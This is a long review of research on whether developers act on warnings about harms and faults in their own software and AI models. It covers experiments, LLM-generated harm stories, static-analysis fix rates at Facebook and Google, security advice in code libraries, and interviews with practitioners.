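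The survey did not report whether people who had taken a course were more likely to act. If courses raised confidence and confidence led to action, multiplying the two associations would give a rough estimate of the effect of courses on action. For confidence in one's own ability, the estimate is 0.30 × 0.16, or about 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any one company.

More confidence is not always an improvement. A course misleads an engineer if it convinces her that her employer will listen when it won't. The survey's measure of confidence also included people's belief that they knew more about ethics than most other developers, but the survey did not test what they knew. Padiyath and colleagues also tried to measure whether people recognise the limits of computing, but the answers were not consistent enough to form a reliable scale. That is unfortunate, because an engineer's willingness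 to accept a failed test may depend more on recognising those limits than on her general interest in ethics.

### Unwilling, unable or too busy

Motivated reasoning is a weak explanation for why most of the engineers who received the technical paper did not follow it. They had little reason to be attached to their data, since they hadn't collected it and had no earlier version of the algorithm to defend. A successful correction would also probably have raised their grades.

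The difficulty of the technical guidance better explains why most engineers did not put it into practice, since those who understood it reduced bias. However, understanding was not randomly assigned, so these engineers may have been better programmers who would have written less biased algorithms without the guidance. The paper that gave the guidance was already written simply and without jargon, so a clearer explanation would probably not have been enough to get most engineers to apply it.

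Lack of time may also have contributed. The engineers with better data worked longer, which suggests that all the engineers had some choice about their hours and worked more when they expected results. Someone with skewed data may have accepted the warning but decided that learning an unfamiliar method was not worth the time. Higher rewards might have changed that decision, although the incentives had the most effect on engineers who already had better data.

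Engineers may also miss a mistake because nothing looks wrong. Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment on how people check their code, using applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. As part of the recruitment process, applicants did a programming task in which it was easy to make a simple mistake. The researchers randomly varied whether the mistake produced an expected or a surprising result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect it when the result was surprising. For instance, if half of them detected it after an expected result, nearly 60% would have done so after a surprising one.

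The applicants wanted a job, which gave them good reason to find their mistakes, so they probably missed them because nothing prompted them to look again. The skewed data in Cowgill's experiment may have created the same problem. It followed a familiar stereotype, so low predictions for women might not have made an engineer suspect an error. The effect of a reminder at the start of the job may have faded by the time the predictions appeared, whereas a warning inside a programming tool could appear at that moment.

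An experiment could separate these explanations by making the correction easier to apply. Researchers could give some engineers the technical paper and others code that applies the same correction in one line. If far more people used the code, difficulty or lack of time was the main obstacle. Giving a third group the paper and two extra days would help show which. If engineers left out even the one-line correction, the researchers could ask them what they thought was wrong with it, then ask the same question of engineers whose results it had improved.

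The clinic engineer has more reason to be unwilling than Cowgill's engineers did, because she has already built her model and told people it is safe. Suppose her manager sends her instructions for correcting the training messages and finds a month later that she hasn't used them. He could give her two free days and help from a colleague who has made such a correction before. If she still doesn't correct the messages, and can't say what is wrong with the correction, he has much better reason to think she doesn't want to know the answer.

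## What developers did when shown possible harms from their own systems

Nahar and colleagues asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own machine-learning projects, and gave each one short, invented stories about how the project might hurt someone. The engineers in Cowgill's experiment, by contrast, received a warning about data that the researchers had supplied.

### How a language model wrote the stories

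While observing a workplace, Nahar and colleagues had noticed that data scientists dismissed familiar headlines about race and gender bias as irrelevant to their own products. They wanted stories that such people would not skim, and took their criteria from *Made to Stick*, a popular book about what makes ideas memorable. Each "sticky story" had to be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the developer's own project. Together, the stories had to cover different kinds of harm and different people.

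The developer first described the system, its purpose and a typical use. OpenAI's GPT-4o then listed people the system might affect, including some the developer would probably overlook. For a film recommender, these might include producers whose income depends on its recommendations. The model wrote a story for each pairing of a person with a type of harm, such as unequal access to opportunities, and then wrote less typical versions of the stories.

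Next, a program sorted the stories into ten clusters and took stories from the five smallest, which were most likely to contain unusual ones. A smaller model checked these for concrete detail, and GPT-4o revised the vague ones up to three times. Finally, GPT-4o picked the two stories with the most serious and widespread harm.

In one story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift, so it postpones the maintenance. David, the only employee who uses that lift, gets stuck in it for hours during a shareholder meeting. An investigation then finds neglected lifts in dozens of other buildings, and the company faces millions in costs.

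For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write ordinary stories of about the same length from a single instruction. They tested 120 stories of each kind, written for 15 applications such as voice assistants and image search.

| Share of stories judged to be | Ordinary | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 2% | 100% |
| Severe | 68% | 99% |
| Surprising | 35% | 78% |
| Relevant | 98% | 89% |

GPT-4o both wrote and judged the stories, but on a sample of 30 its judgments closely matched a researcher's on everything except severity, where it too often rated ordinary stories as severe. The sticky stories also covered a wider range of subjects, but were somewhat less relevant because a few were too dramatic for a developer to relate to.

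### What the developers did

People who volunteer for a study of ethics tools often care about the subject already. Nahar and colleagues therefore advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models in general, and screened out people who reported a strong interest in responsible AI. Even so, five of the 29 participants were champions, who promoted responsible AI at work without being asked.

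In sessions of about an hour, the participants worked through two parts of a Microsoft assessment form in random order. One part covered unfair allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other covered outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people. Everyone did their first part without stories. For their second, they were randomly assigned to see either ordinary or sticky stories. They thought aloud while a researcher listened.

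| Average per person | Ordinary group, no stories | Ordinary group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Subcategories of harm | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

Based on the averages, 13 people read ordinary stories and 16 read sticky ones. Readers of ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one reader asked whether they could just copy and paste the most relevant story as their answer. Readers of sticky stories usually went through them one at a time and considered whether each could really happen.

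Two coders looked for signs of critical reflection in the transcripts. The most common sign was surprise or enthusiasm, which 15 readers of sticky stories and two readers of ordinary ones showed. This is weak evidence of reflection, since the researchers had selected the sticky stories for being surprising. Nine readers of sticky stories connected them to past incidents or wider systems, compared with four readers of ordinary stories, which is stronger evidence. Only readers of sticky stories questioned their own assumptions or revised their views as they talked.

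### How large the effect was

Readers of sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as readers of ordinary ones, so the claim in the paper's introduction that they spent "10 times more" time identifying harms cannot describe total time. It may refer loosely to the increase over the first task, which was 11.2 minutes for readers of sticky stories and 0.8 minutes for readers of ordinary ones. The first increase is 14 times the second, but this ratio is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. If the increase for ordinary stories had been two minutes, the ratio would have been less than six.

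Participants always did the task without stories first, so any change after they read a story could be partly or wholly due to practice or tiredness. The comparison between the two kinds of story is much more reliable because both groups did the tasks in the same order.

Before anyone saw a story, the people who would later read sticky stories spent about two minutes less on the first task than the others, a difference that was just statistically significant. Some of them may have been unusually quick on the first task and would have taken longer on the second anyway. But the gap on the second task was much larger, at more than eight minutes, and the effect remained large after the researchers adjusted for first-task time.

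The result for categories of harm weakens more on closer examination. Readers of sticky stories added about 4.5 times as many new categories as the ordinary group, but they had found fewer in the first task and so had more left to find. Across both tasks, the sticky group found 2.19 categories per person and the ordinary group found 1.54, a difference of about 40%.

Part of that difference may also come from how the researchers scored participants' responses. They classified these using a list of harms from earlier research, and they had used the same list to choose harms for the sticky stories. A participant could therefore add a category to their count just by restating a sticky story. Many did more than that, but the count doesn't show which ideas developers worked out themselves and which they read on the screen.

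People also slow down when they are confused, but the transcripts suggest that participants spent most of the extra time thinking about the project. Two 175-word stories take a couple of minutes to read. Participants could ask for up to three more, and one spent 31 minutes on all five.

### From dismissal to changed practice

Nahar and colleagues sorted the participants by their initial attitude to responsible AI. Besides the five champions, two dismissed it outright, six called it important but did little about it, seven followed their employer's rules, and nine knew little about it. The champions looked for harms in much the same way whichever stories they saw. The differences appeared among the other participants, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

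One of the two developers who dismissed responsible AI worked on code-generation software and said that societal harms in that field were very low. This developer spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. The developer then read a sticky story and called it "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but went on to think of a related problem: a model trained mostly on English might work badly on code written by people who use other languages. By the end, the developer conceded that some problems they had seen as mere tool issues counted as responsible AI.

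This developer did not have to believe the story for it to be useful. Similarly, another participant first called a story "a little far-fetched" and then connected it to their own experience of harassment. Both reactions would look like resistance to someone who heard only the first sentence.

Another participant said that stereotyping did not apply to their system, but added stereotyping harms after reading a story that reminded them of their wife's country. Among participants who called responsible AI important but did little about it, those who read sticky stories went on to make specific plans, while those who read ordinary stories did not. Both people who began by dismissing the subject happened to receive sticky stories, so nobody knows whether ordinary stories would have had the same effect on them.

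Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants what they had done since, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes at work, including recruiting more varied people for data collection, checking data for safety before training on it, and labelling data more strictly. The developer who had at first dismissed responsible AI now reported several layers of safety and legal filters. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing, one spoke vaguely of using AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not yet acted on them.

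Six out of 16 would be a high proportion for a one-hour session, even if none of the other readers of sticky stories changed anything. But people who had done something were more likely to answer, and the question made it easy for them to credit the session for improvements they might have made anyway. The changes also vary in value. One team had rewritten its terms and conditions to explain its safeguards, which may inform users without making the system any safer.

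### Real incidents and invented ones

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that shows people news reports about AI failures and invented stories while they write a prompt, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. The news reports are true but usually concern another company's product, whereas the invented stories can concern the developer's own.

Farsight compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. If any are similar in meaning, a warning symbol shows how many, and a sidebar lists their headlines next to possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. Users can also open a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, the people affected and the harms to each, and add their own ideas. Because the warning is based on how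 closely a prompt resembles past news, it is only a rough guide to danger and might miss a new kind of harmful application.

The tool's 42 testers were Google employees who volunteered, and half were software engineers. They rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5 on average, and many had never tried to foresee harms. As a group they were not advocates for responsible AI, though volunteers may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues. The researchers chose the applications they assessed, so no tester had to criticise their own work.

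Each person first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a filter for toxic text using one of three aids, which were Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight without the diagram, and a document containing existing guidance and a list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than the first time, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. This result is stronger than the one for sticky stories because the participants had no examples in front of them when they made the final list. They had learned to look for harms differently, at least for the rest of the session. Many now began with who might use a product and how, instead of with its technical faults.

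It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth finding. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms without knowing which tool had been involved. The average ratings for likelihood and severity did not detectably change. However, agreement between the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily miss a real change in quality. They also show how hard it would be to tell whether a developer who lists eight harms has better judgement than one who lists five.

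Testers were lukewarm about the panel of real incidents. They rated it lower than Farsight's other features because the incidents were often not very relevant and took time to read, although several participants had told Wang and colleagues during the tool's design that examples of actual harm would help them. While testers worked on the toxicity filter, the panel often showed a report about bias in software that detects emotion in text. Some saw at once that their filter could have the same fault, while others passed over the report. A real incident helps only if readers see how it applies to their own system, which a fictional example tailored to that system shows them.

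*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that collects articles from technology magazines and uses a language model to summarise the undesirable consequences they describe, which makes real events quicker to read about. Nine computer science researchers listed such consequences for their own field, first from memory, then with a web search and finally with BLIP. They added an average of 7.00 with BLIP after running out of other ideas. Because they could read new consequences directly from the screen, the count shows that the catalogue contained things they had missed, but it doesn't show that they had become better at foreseeing harm.

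These researchers already knew about the topic, and two of them worked on ethics, privacy or security. In a second study, six researchers each found several consequences relevant to their own projects, in less than 15 minutes on average. This study is closer to how engineers treat their own systems, but researchers who agree to spend time on such a search are probably not very resistant to learning about possible harms. When Pang and colleagues checked 50 of the summaries against the original articles, they found that eight were inaccurate.

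AHA!, a tool that Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, is closer to the sticky stories. *RiskLens* (2026) describes it as using a language model to generate examples of how an AI system's failures could harm different groups of people. Wang and colleagues report that its creators evaluated it by interviewing responsible-AI researchers. Because these researchers look for harms professionally, their opinions can help improve the examples but provide little evidence of how a developer who would rather skip the exercise would respond. Nahar and colleagues suspected that evaluations of such tools generally had this limitation, which is why they took such care over recruitment.

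### Incident reports in the classroom

A class can give people more time with real incidents than a sidebar can. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute class built around the database. Each student read summaries of ten incidents, chose one and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams then looked for a recent incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

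The students had chosen an elective on the social and ethical effects of AI, so they were already interested, although most had no previous training in AI ethics. Before and after the class, thirty of them named the value they thought was most urgent for the responsible use of machine learning.

| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
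| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Eighteen students gave the same answer both times. The overall shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.22 on one test and 0.34 on another), and the study had no control group. Feffer and colleagues describe these p-values as "somewhat close" to the usual threshold of 0.05, which is generous even given the small sample.

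The shift towards safety may also reflect which incidents the students read. About half of the incidents they found most interesting concerned safety, including several self-driving car crashes. Reading about many crashes could make safety seem urgent even to someone whose own product carries mainly privacy risks.

Two-thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course. Most still believed that machine-learning experts should prevent harm, but the incidents had not given them a clearer idea of how to do it. One student suspected that many engineers had known about the dangers and done nothing until the media took an interest.

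### Attention or calibration

None of these studies collected developers' estimates of how likely a harm was and then checked them, so none measured calibration. The best-supported conclusion is that tailored, detailed examples make developers spend longer looking for harms and consider more kinds of them. Whether their confidence becomes more accurate depends on how they use the examples.

A generated story can be useful to an engineer if it describes a way her model could fail that she had not thought of. If she had already thought of every way it could fail, then by Bayes' rule the story should hardly change her confidence, since a language model can write an alarming story about any system, safe or unsafe.

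Suppose the clinic engineer reads about a man who types a message for his mother: "Mum's a bit tired and her arm feels heavy." The model, trained on patients' own descriptions, labels the message "routine", and the mother dies of a heart attack. The engineer had not thought about messages from relatives. If she now thinks there is a 3% chance that such messages make her model unsafe, her confidence should fall from 95% to about 92%.

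Five such stories about unrelated problems, each with a 3% chance of being real, would lower her confidence to about 82%. But if the vivid details led her to put each chance at 20%, her confidence would fall to about 31%, and she might scrap a model that was better than the nurses. Nahar and colleagues chose severe stories partly because research shows that people's judgements of risk depend heavily on how an outcome makes them feel. Severe stories are good for getting attention, but they probably also lead people to overestimate the risk.

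Exaggeration may be a small danger for a developer who had assumed there was nothing to find. The developer who called a story implausible and then found a related problem does not seem to have overreacted. Exaggeration is a larger danger for someone who already worries about her system, or who has time to fix only one fault and picks the one with the most dramatic story.

The stories may not need drama to hold developers' attention. The sticky stories differed from the ordinary ones in several ages at once, and by far the largest difference was in concrete detail. Perhaps developers paid attention because the stories described exactly what went wrong and for whom, and would have done so even if David had only waited ten minutes for a repair. Researchers could test this by giving some developers equally detailed stories with mild consequences.

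*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool designed to produce specific risks without a dramatic plot. Inside an online whiteboard, a language model proposes one risk at a time in fewer than ten words. The tool's instructions treat "Creates bias in the system" as too vague and require an explanation of how the risk would appear in practice, for example through a hiring tool that marks down CVs with non-English names. A separate feature searches the web for related incidents, so a developer could check whether a risk the model proposed has a real precedent.

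Even with a precedent, the clinic engineer would not know how often her own model fails. To find out, she could collect 150 urgent messages typed by relatives and see how the model sorts them. If it files none of them under "routine", she can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of such messages. If it files ten there, she will know that the failure happens and won't have to judge how plausible the story was.

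## When developers act on warnings from their tools

Large software companies automatically check their engineers' code for faults, so they can count how often engineers act on unwelcome findings about their own work. The usual method is static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. It can detect, for example, that a clinic's booking form will crash if a patient leaves the date of birth blank. The fix rate is the share of reported faults that developers repair. It measures how often developers act on warnings, but not whether they believe them.

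### The same analysis, delivered in two ways

Distefano and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, describe how Facebook introduced an analyser called Infer. At first the team ran it every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app. They looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

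The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, where a colleague reads new code before it joins the company's shared code. Infer's findings appeared as comments on the change, usually within about 15 minutes. The fix rate rose to over 70%.

The first list was short, but chance can't explain the difference. At a 70% fix rate, developers would have fixed 14 of 20 issues. False alarms can't explain it either, because the team used the same analysis both times and believed that fewer than 20% of its reports were wrong.

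Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team and offered two explanations. The first was that switching tasks takes effort. A developer who receives a report about old code has to set aside her current work and remember how the old code works, whereas during code review she is already thinking about the code. The second was that the report may not be relevant to the person who receives it. Whoever wrote the faulty code may have left the company, and the developer who gets the report instead may not be working on anything that depends on that code.

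The code review comments and the nightly list differed in more than timing. During code review, Infer normally reported only faults that the new change had introduced, while the nightly list covered an app that people were already using. Serious faults in such an app have often already been found in other ways, so those that remain may matter less. Reviewers could also see Infer's comments, so developers may have found them harder to ignore. The comparison shows that delivery can matter a great deal, but not how much each difference contributed.

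Separate lists of warnings can work for people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers go through the findings of another analyser, Zoncolan, and send the real problems to product teams with advice on fixing them. In six months this list led to action on 122 severe problems, compared with 211 that Zoncolan caught during code review.

### Google's rule on false alarms

Putting warnings into code review did not work the first time at Google. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) describe three failed attempts to introduce an analyser called FindBugs. The first was a central dashboard, which few engineers visited. For the second, the team filed reports of the most important faults, and in 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. The third put the warnings into code review. Google dropped it in 2011 after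 developers lost confidence in the warnings because too many seemed wrong or unimportant.

During one week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these but fixed only 16%. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix, so the low fix rate does not necessarily mean that engineers disbelieved the tool.

In Tricorder, Google's later system, a warning is an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. The category includes correct warnings that developers don't understand, but excludes mistaken ones that prompt them to tidy up the code. Google allows an analyser to comment during code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues admit that they chose this figure somewhat arbitrarily, though it seems to suit developers.

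To enforce the rule, the Tricorder team compares clicks on two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If an analyser gets too many "Not useful" clicks, the team switches it off until its creators improve it. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. This ratio of about 5% leaves out developers who ignored a warning without clicking either button, so the true share of effective false positives could be much higher.

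Developers can seem to be resisting a warning when they are confused by it. One of Google's checks warned developers when they gave a text-formatting function more values than it could use. About once a week, someone reported that the check was wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders. The check was right every time, because the function recognised only one type of placeholder and developers were also using others. The team rewrote the warning to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

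Sadowski and colleagues also found that developers have "a strong bias to ignore static analysis", and that false alarms and poor reporting let them justify it. That would fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, but a developer with a deadline also has good reason to ignore a tool that wastes her time, even if she isn't attached to her code.

Letting engineers switch off any test whose results they did not act on would be risky for safety tests, because they might first switch off the ones with the least welcome results. Facebook tolerates more false alarms from security and privacy checks than from style checks, because a missed security fault does more harm. A company could also ask someone outside the team to examine a sample of dismissed warnings before deciding that a test is at fault.

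### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

A test can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 components are faulty. An analyser that detects 90% of the faulty components but also flags 5% of the sound ones would give about 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones.

| | Components | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 9 |
| Sound | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58.5 |

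If 10 of 1,000 components are faulty, a tool that flags 90% of faulty components and 5% of sound ones will produce about 59 warnings, of which only 9, or 15%, are real. Most of the warnings are false because sound components outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1. A warning is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.90/0.05 = 18, but those odds started at only 1 to 99.

A developer who checks ten of these warnings has a 19% chance of finding that all ten are false, which would suggest to them that the tool is useless. Someone who ignored a warning before an accident may have already investigated dozens of false ones, even if ignoring it looks inexcusable afterward.

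Whether it is reasonable for a developer to ignore the warnings depends on how much harm a fault would do. She would have to check 6.5 warnings, on average, to find one real fault, which would take a little over three hours at half an hour each. That is worth doing if the fault would lose a patient's urgent message, but not if it would put a button in the wrong place.

For 90% of the warnings to be real, the analyser could give a false alarm for only about one sound component in 1,000, assuming it still detected nine of the ten faults. Adjusting an analyser to give fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more faults. Developers could instead run a second, equally accurate check on the components that triggered a warning. Provided the two checks make different mistakes, the second would confirm about 8 of the 9 real faults and only 2 or 3 of the false alarms, so about 77% of the remaining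 warnings would be real.

### Security advice inside a programming library

Companies' records rarely show what developers would have done without a warning. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, using PyCrypto, a library of encryption code for Python. Many of its encryption methods are out of date, and a program that uses them will run normally but leave its data easy to steal.

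The researchers emailed 38,533 Python developers and advertised in forums, and got 53 valid participants, who had written software for 16 years on average. Participants imagined they were working on an app for volunteers who collect sensitive information in dangerous places. They had to encrypt a text, create an encryption key, and store the key safely.

Some participants, chosen at random, used a version of PyCrypto with built-in security advice, and the others used the ordinary library. If code written with the modified version ran but used a weak method, a message showed the line responsible, the danger, secure code to use instead and a way to turn the message off.

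The message appeared for 11 insecure solutions, and participants made 8 of them (73%) secure. Without the message, participants secured only 1 of 22 comparable solutions. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 73% as a share of participants rather than solutions.

On the encryption task, two of the seven people who saw the message left their code insecure. One tried to turn the message off and the other ignored it. Yet all seven judged the security of their final code correctly, so these two evidently knew it was insecure. They accepted the finding but did not act on it, perhaps because the app was imaginary. The key-storage task was less encouraging, with 73% of judgements correct in the group with the advice and 100% in the comparison group.

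The effect of the advice on the code is too large to be a fluke, but the 73% rate is uncertain. Five more people saw the message and then quit the study. If all five had left one solution insecure, the rate would fall to 50% (8 of 16). The participants were also unpaid volunteers, who may care more than most developers about doing such tasks well. Gorski and colleagues tested only one design.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants were seeing the message for the first time, about code they had just written, and it was never a false alarm because the researchers had programmed it to appear only for methods known to be weak. A developer who sees similar messages every day, some of them wrong, may respond much less. The message covered only half of the insecure solutions in its group, so a developer who saw no warning could not conclude that her code was safe.

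### When AI writes the code or the warning

AI assistants suggest code that looks finished, which can give developers a reason to disregard a warning. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords. In three of the four conditions, an assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easy to guess. Of the developers notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion. This is close to the 27% of solutions that stayed insecure after Gorski's message, but the developers'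 beliefs differed between the studies. Those in the 2025 study mistakenly thought the code was secure, and many were confident about it.

Telling developers to make their code secure seems to help. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave students and freelancers a similar task and concluded that AI tools were not enough without explicit security instructions.

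AI systems now also write many of the comments that developers receive during code review. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 such comments in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 73% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67% of those from Cursor and 55% of those from OpenAI's Codex. The comments ranged from spelling to serious faults, and a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. An earlier study that the paper cites found that 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved, so the rate depends on the setting.

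Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made correction, compared with 64.6% of comments without one. Easy problems may be more likely to come with a correction, but the gap was similar (74% against 61%) among comments about code that did not work properly.

The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The table gives the most common responses, calculated from the published counts. Core developers are roughly the most active fifth in each project.

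| Response | Core developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| The code is like that on purpose | 29% | 17% |
| The comment is wrong | 11% | 19% |
| Accepted, but not marked as resolved | 19% | 32% |

Core developers more often defended the code as intentional. They know their projects best, which could have given them either good reasons or convincing excuses, and the discussions don't show which. Developers had replied to only 7% of the unresolved comments, so their reasons for leaving most of them unresolved are unknown.

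Security warnings about AI-written code are harder to trace through to a repair. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 security-related code changes written by AI, and an analyser found new problems in 15.4% of them. Among the changes written by Cursor, it found problems in 11% of those developers accepted and 20% of those they rejected. But the researchers ran the analyser themselves, so the developers may never have seen its warnings. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) cites recent research in which some security claims made by AI agents matched no real weakness.

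### From faulty code to a model's behaviour

There seem to be no comparable fix rates for findings about how an AI application behaves, such as a clinic's model misjudging urgent messages. As with warnings about code, an engineer is probably more likely to act on a failed test if it arrives while she is working on the relevant version of the model, concerns something she is responsible for, and comes with a practical next step. A full safety test may take days, but the clinic could run a small one on every new version and save the full test for the final candidate.

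A safety finding about an AI model is harder to confirm than an analyser's warning about ordinary code. If an analyser reports that a booking form crashes without a date of birth, the engineer can leave the field blank and see whether it crashes. If her model classifies one description of a stroke as "routine", that error alone doesn't show that the model is worse than the nurses, who also make mistakes. To know whether the finding should stop the launch, she needs to test the model on many messages and compare it fairly with the nurses.

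The closest parallel in code to safety findings about AI systems may be concurrency errors, in which two parts of a program interfere only when they run at the same time. Distefano and colleagues report that developers fixed about 50% of these, lower than Infer's usual rate, but developers said they valued the reports because these errors are hard to track down. A low fix rate for safety findings would also be poor evidence that engineers dismissed them.

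Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A developer can often fix a crash by changing a few lines and running the analyser again, but no single line in a model makes it misjudge strokes. Suppose a model misfiles 12 of 200 stroke messages, and the engineer adds those 12 to its training data. The model may then pass the same test because it has learned those messages, while still missing strokes that patients describe differently. Or it may start marking every headache as urgent, leaving the nurses with too many messages to answer in time. The clinic should test the model on unseen stroke messages and on ordinary headaches before it counts the fault as fixed.

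## How engineers set safety concerns aside at work

Company records can show that a developer did not act on a warning, but they rarely show why. To find the reasons, researchers have sat in on meetings and questioned people who build AI systems and other software. This brings them closer to ordinary work than an experiment does. But they could not give the same engineer more time, more authority or a better explanation and see what changed, so they had to infer reasons from what engineers did and said.

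### Twenty-two hours at one company

Nahar and colleagues got the idea for their stories at a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt a responsible-AI process. Between April and November 2023 they observed three meetings of the governance team that ran the process, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a member of that team and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers.

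One data scientist filled in the part of a design template that traced her data sources, which helped with her task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. In the project meetings that teams invited governance staff to, responsible AI came up once, in passing. After several project meetings, the researchers asked a data scientist what concerns the project might raise. The data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

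Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is part of the cause. Stories about unfair AI are mostly about race and gender, so staff whose project involved neither may have thought they had nothing to check, and overlooked privacy, safety and bias against other groups. They could then sincerely answer "none". This fits the later experiment, in which developers who read stories about harms found new ones in their own projects. It does not explain why the data scientist also skipped validation, which has no particular connection with race or gender.

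Deadlines could explain both omissions. Staff saw neglecting responsible AI as a smaller risk than delivering late to a client. The governance team had given them instructions, training and personal coaching, but these did not give them more time, and they still did the minimum when their managers asked. Lack of guidance was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

The data scientist who saw no concerns may also have been right. Nahar and colleagues do not describe any independent check of the project, and someone who had considered the question months earlier could have answered just as fast. Because the organisation had brought them in to help with the process, the researchers may have been inclined to see a quick "no" as resistance.

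The researchers could not record the meetings, so they relied on about 50 pages of notes. They also missed the informal conversations, in which staff may have talked about risks more freely. They had heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere, but they warn against generalising from one organisation.

### What developers worry about and what they do

Most developers who use AI start with a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on a large amount of general data. They often fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own examples. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86 others, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by type of failure. A case could count under several types.

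| Concern | Raised by interviewees | Survey respondents who called it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 of 16 | 78% | 32% |
| Unreliable model | 8 of 16 | 87% | 50% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 of 16 | 87% | 2% |
| Content of the fine-tuning data | 7 of 16 | 97% | 8% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 of 16 | 81% | 31% |
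| Content of the pre-training data | 5 of 16 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 5 of 16 | 87% | 28% |

These developers do not seem to have been indifferent, since large majorities rated every concern as important, although agreeing that a danger matters is easy when a survey names it. In the interviews, where people had to think of the dangers themselves, only about a third mentioned misuse, which is common among the incidents. The incidents are an imperfect guide to what developers should worry about, because the public notices a chatbot's bad advice more readily than a flaw in its training data.

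Gao and colleagues conclude that awareness is high but that practice is often inadequate, especially early in a project. In the interviews, 14 of the 16 developers described testing the model for safety, but only five described reading about a model's known weaknesses and only three described looking at what was in the datasets. The survey cannot confirm this contrast because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which left out the early steps. Three of 16 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 46%, and some developers may have examined their data without mentioning it.

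For the practices the survey did cover, the gap looks smaller. Respondents rated eight of them on a scale from 1 (not done at all) to 4 (a critical priority), and the averages ranged from 2.86 for collecting users' feedback on safety to 3.25 for ensuring the quality of datasets. Only 16% gave a low priority to safety testing of the model's own behaviour, compared with 27% for safety testing against misuse.

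But "testing" covered very different amounts of work. One interviewee picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. All of them could truthfully report regular testing. Random checks may have been adequate for many participants, since only about a tenth worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or seriously damage property or the environment.

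When Gao and colleagues asked what made safety work difficult, 86% of respondents agreed that they lacked technical knowledge, 84% that documentation was poor, 83% that they had too few staff, and 74% that they had too little money and time. These obstacles are real, since a developer cannot inspect training data that the supplier has not described. One interviewee complained that "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough".

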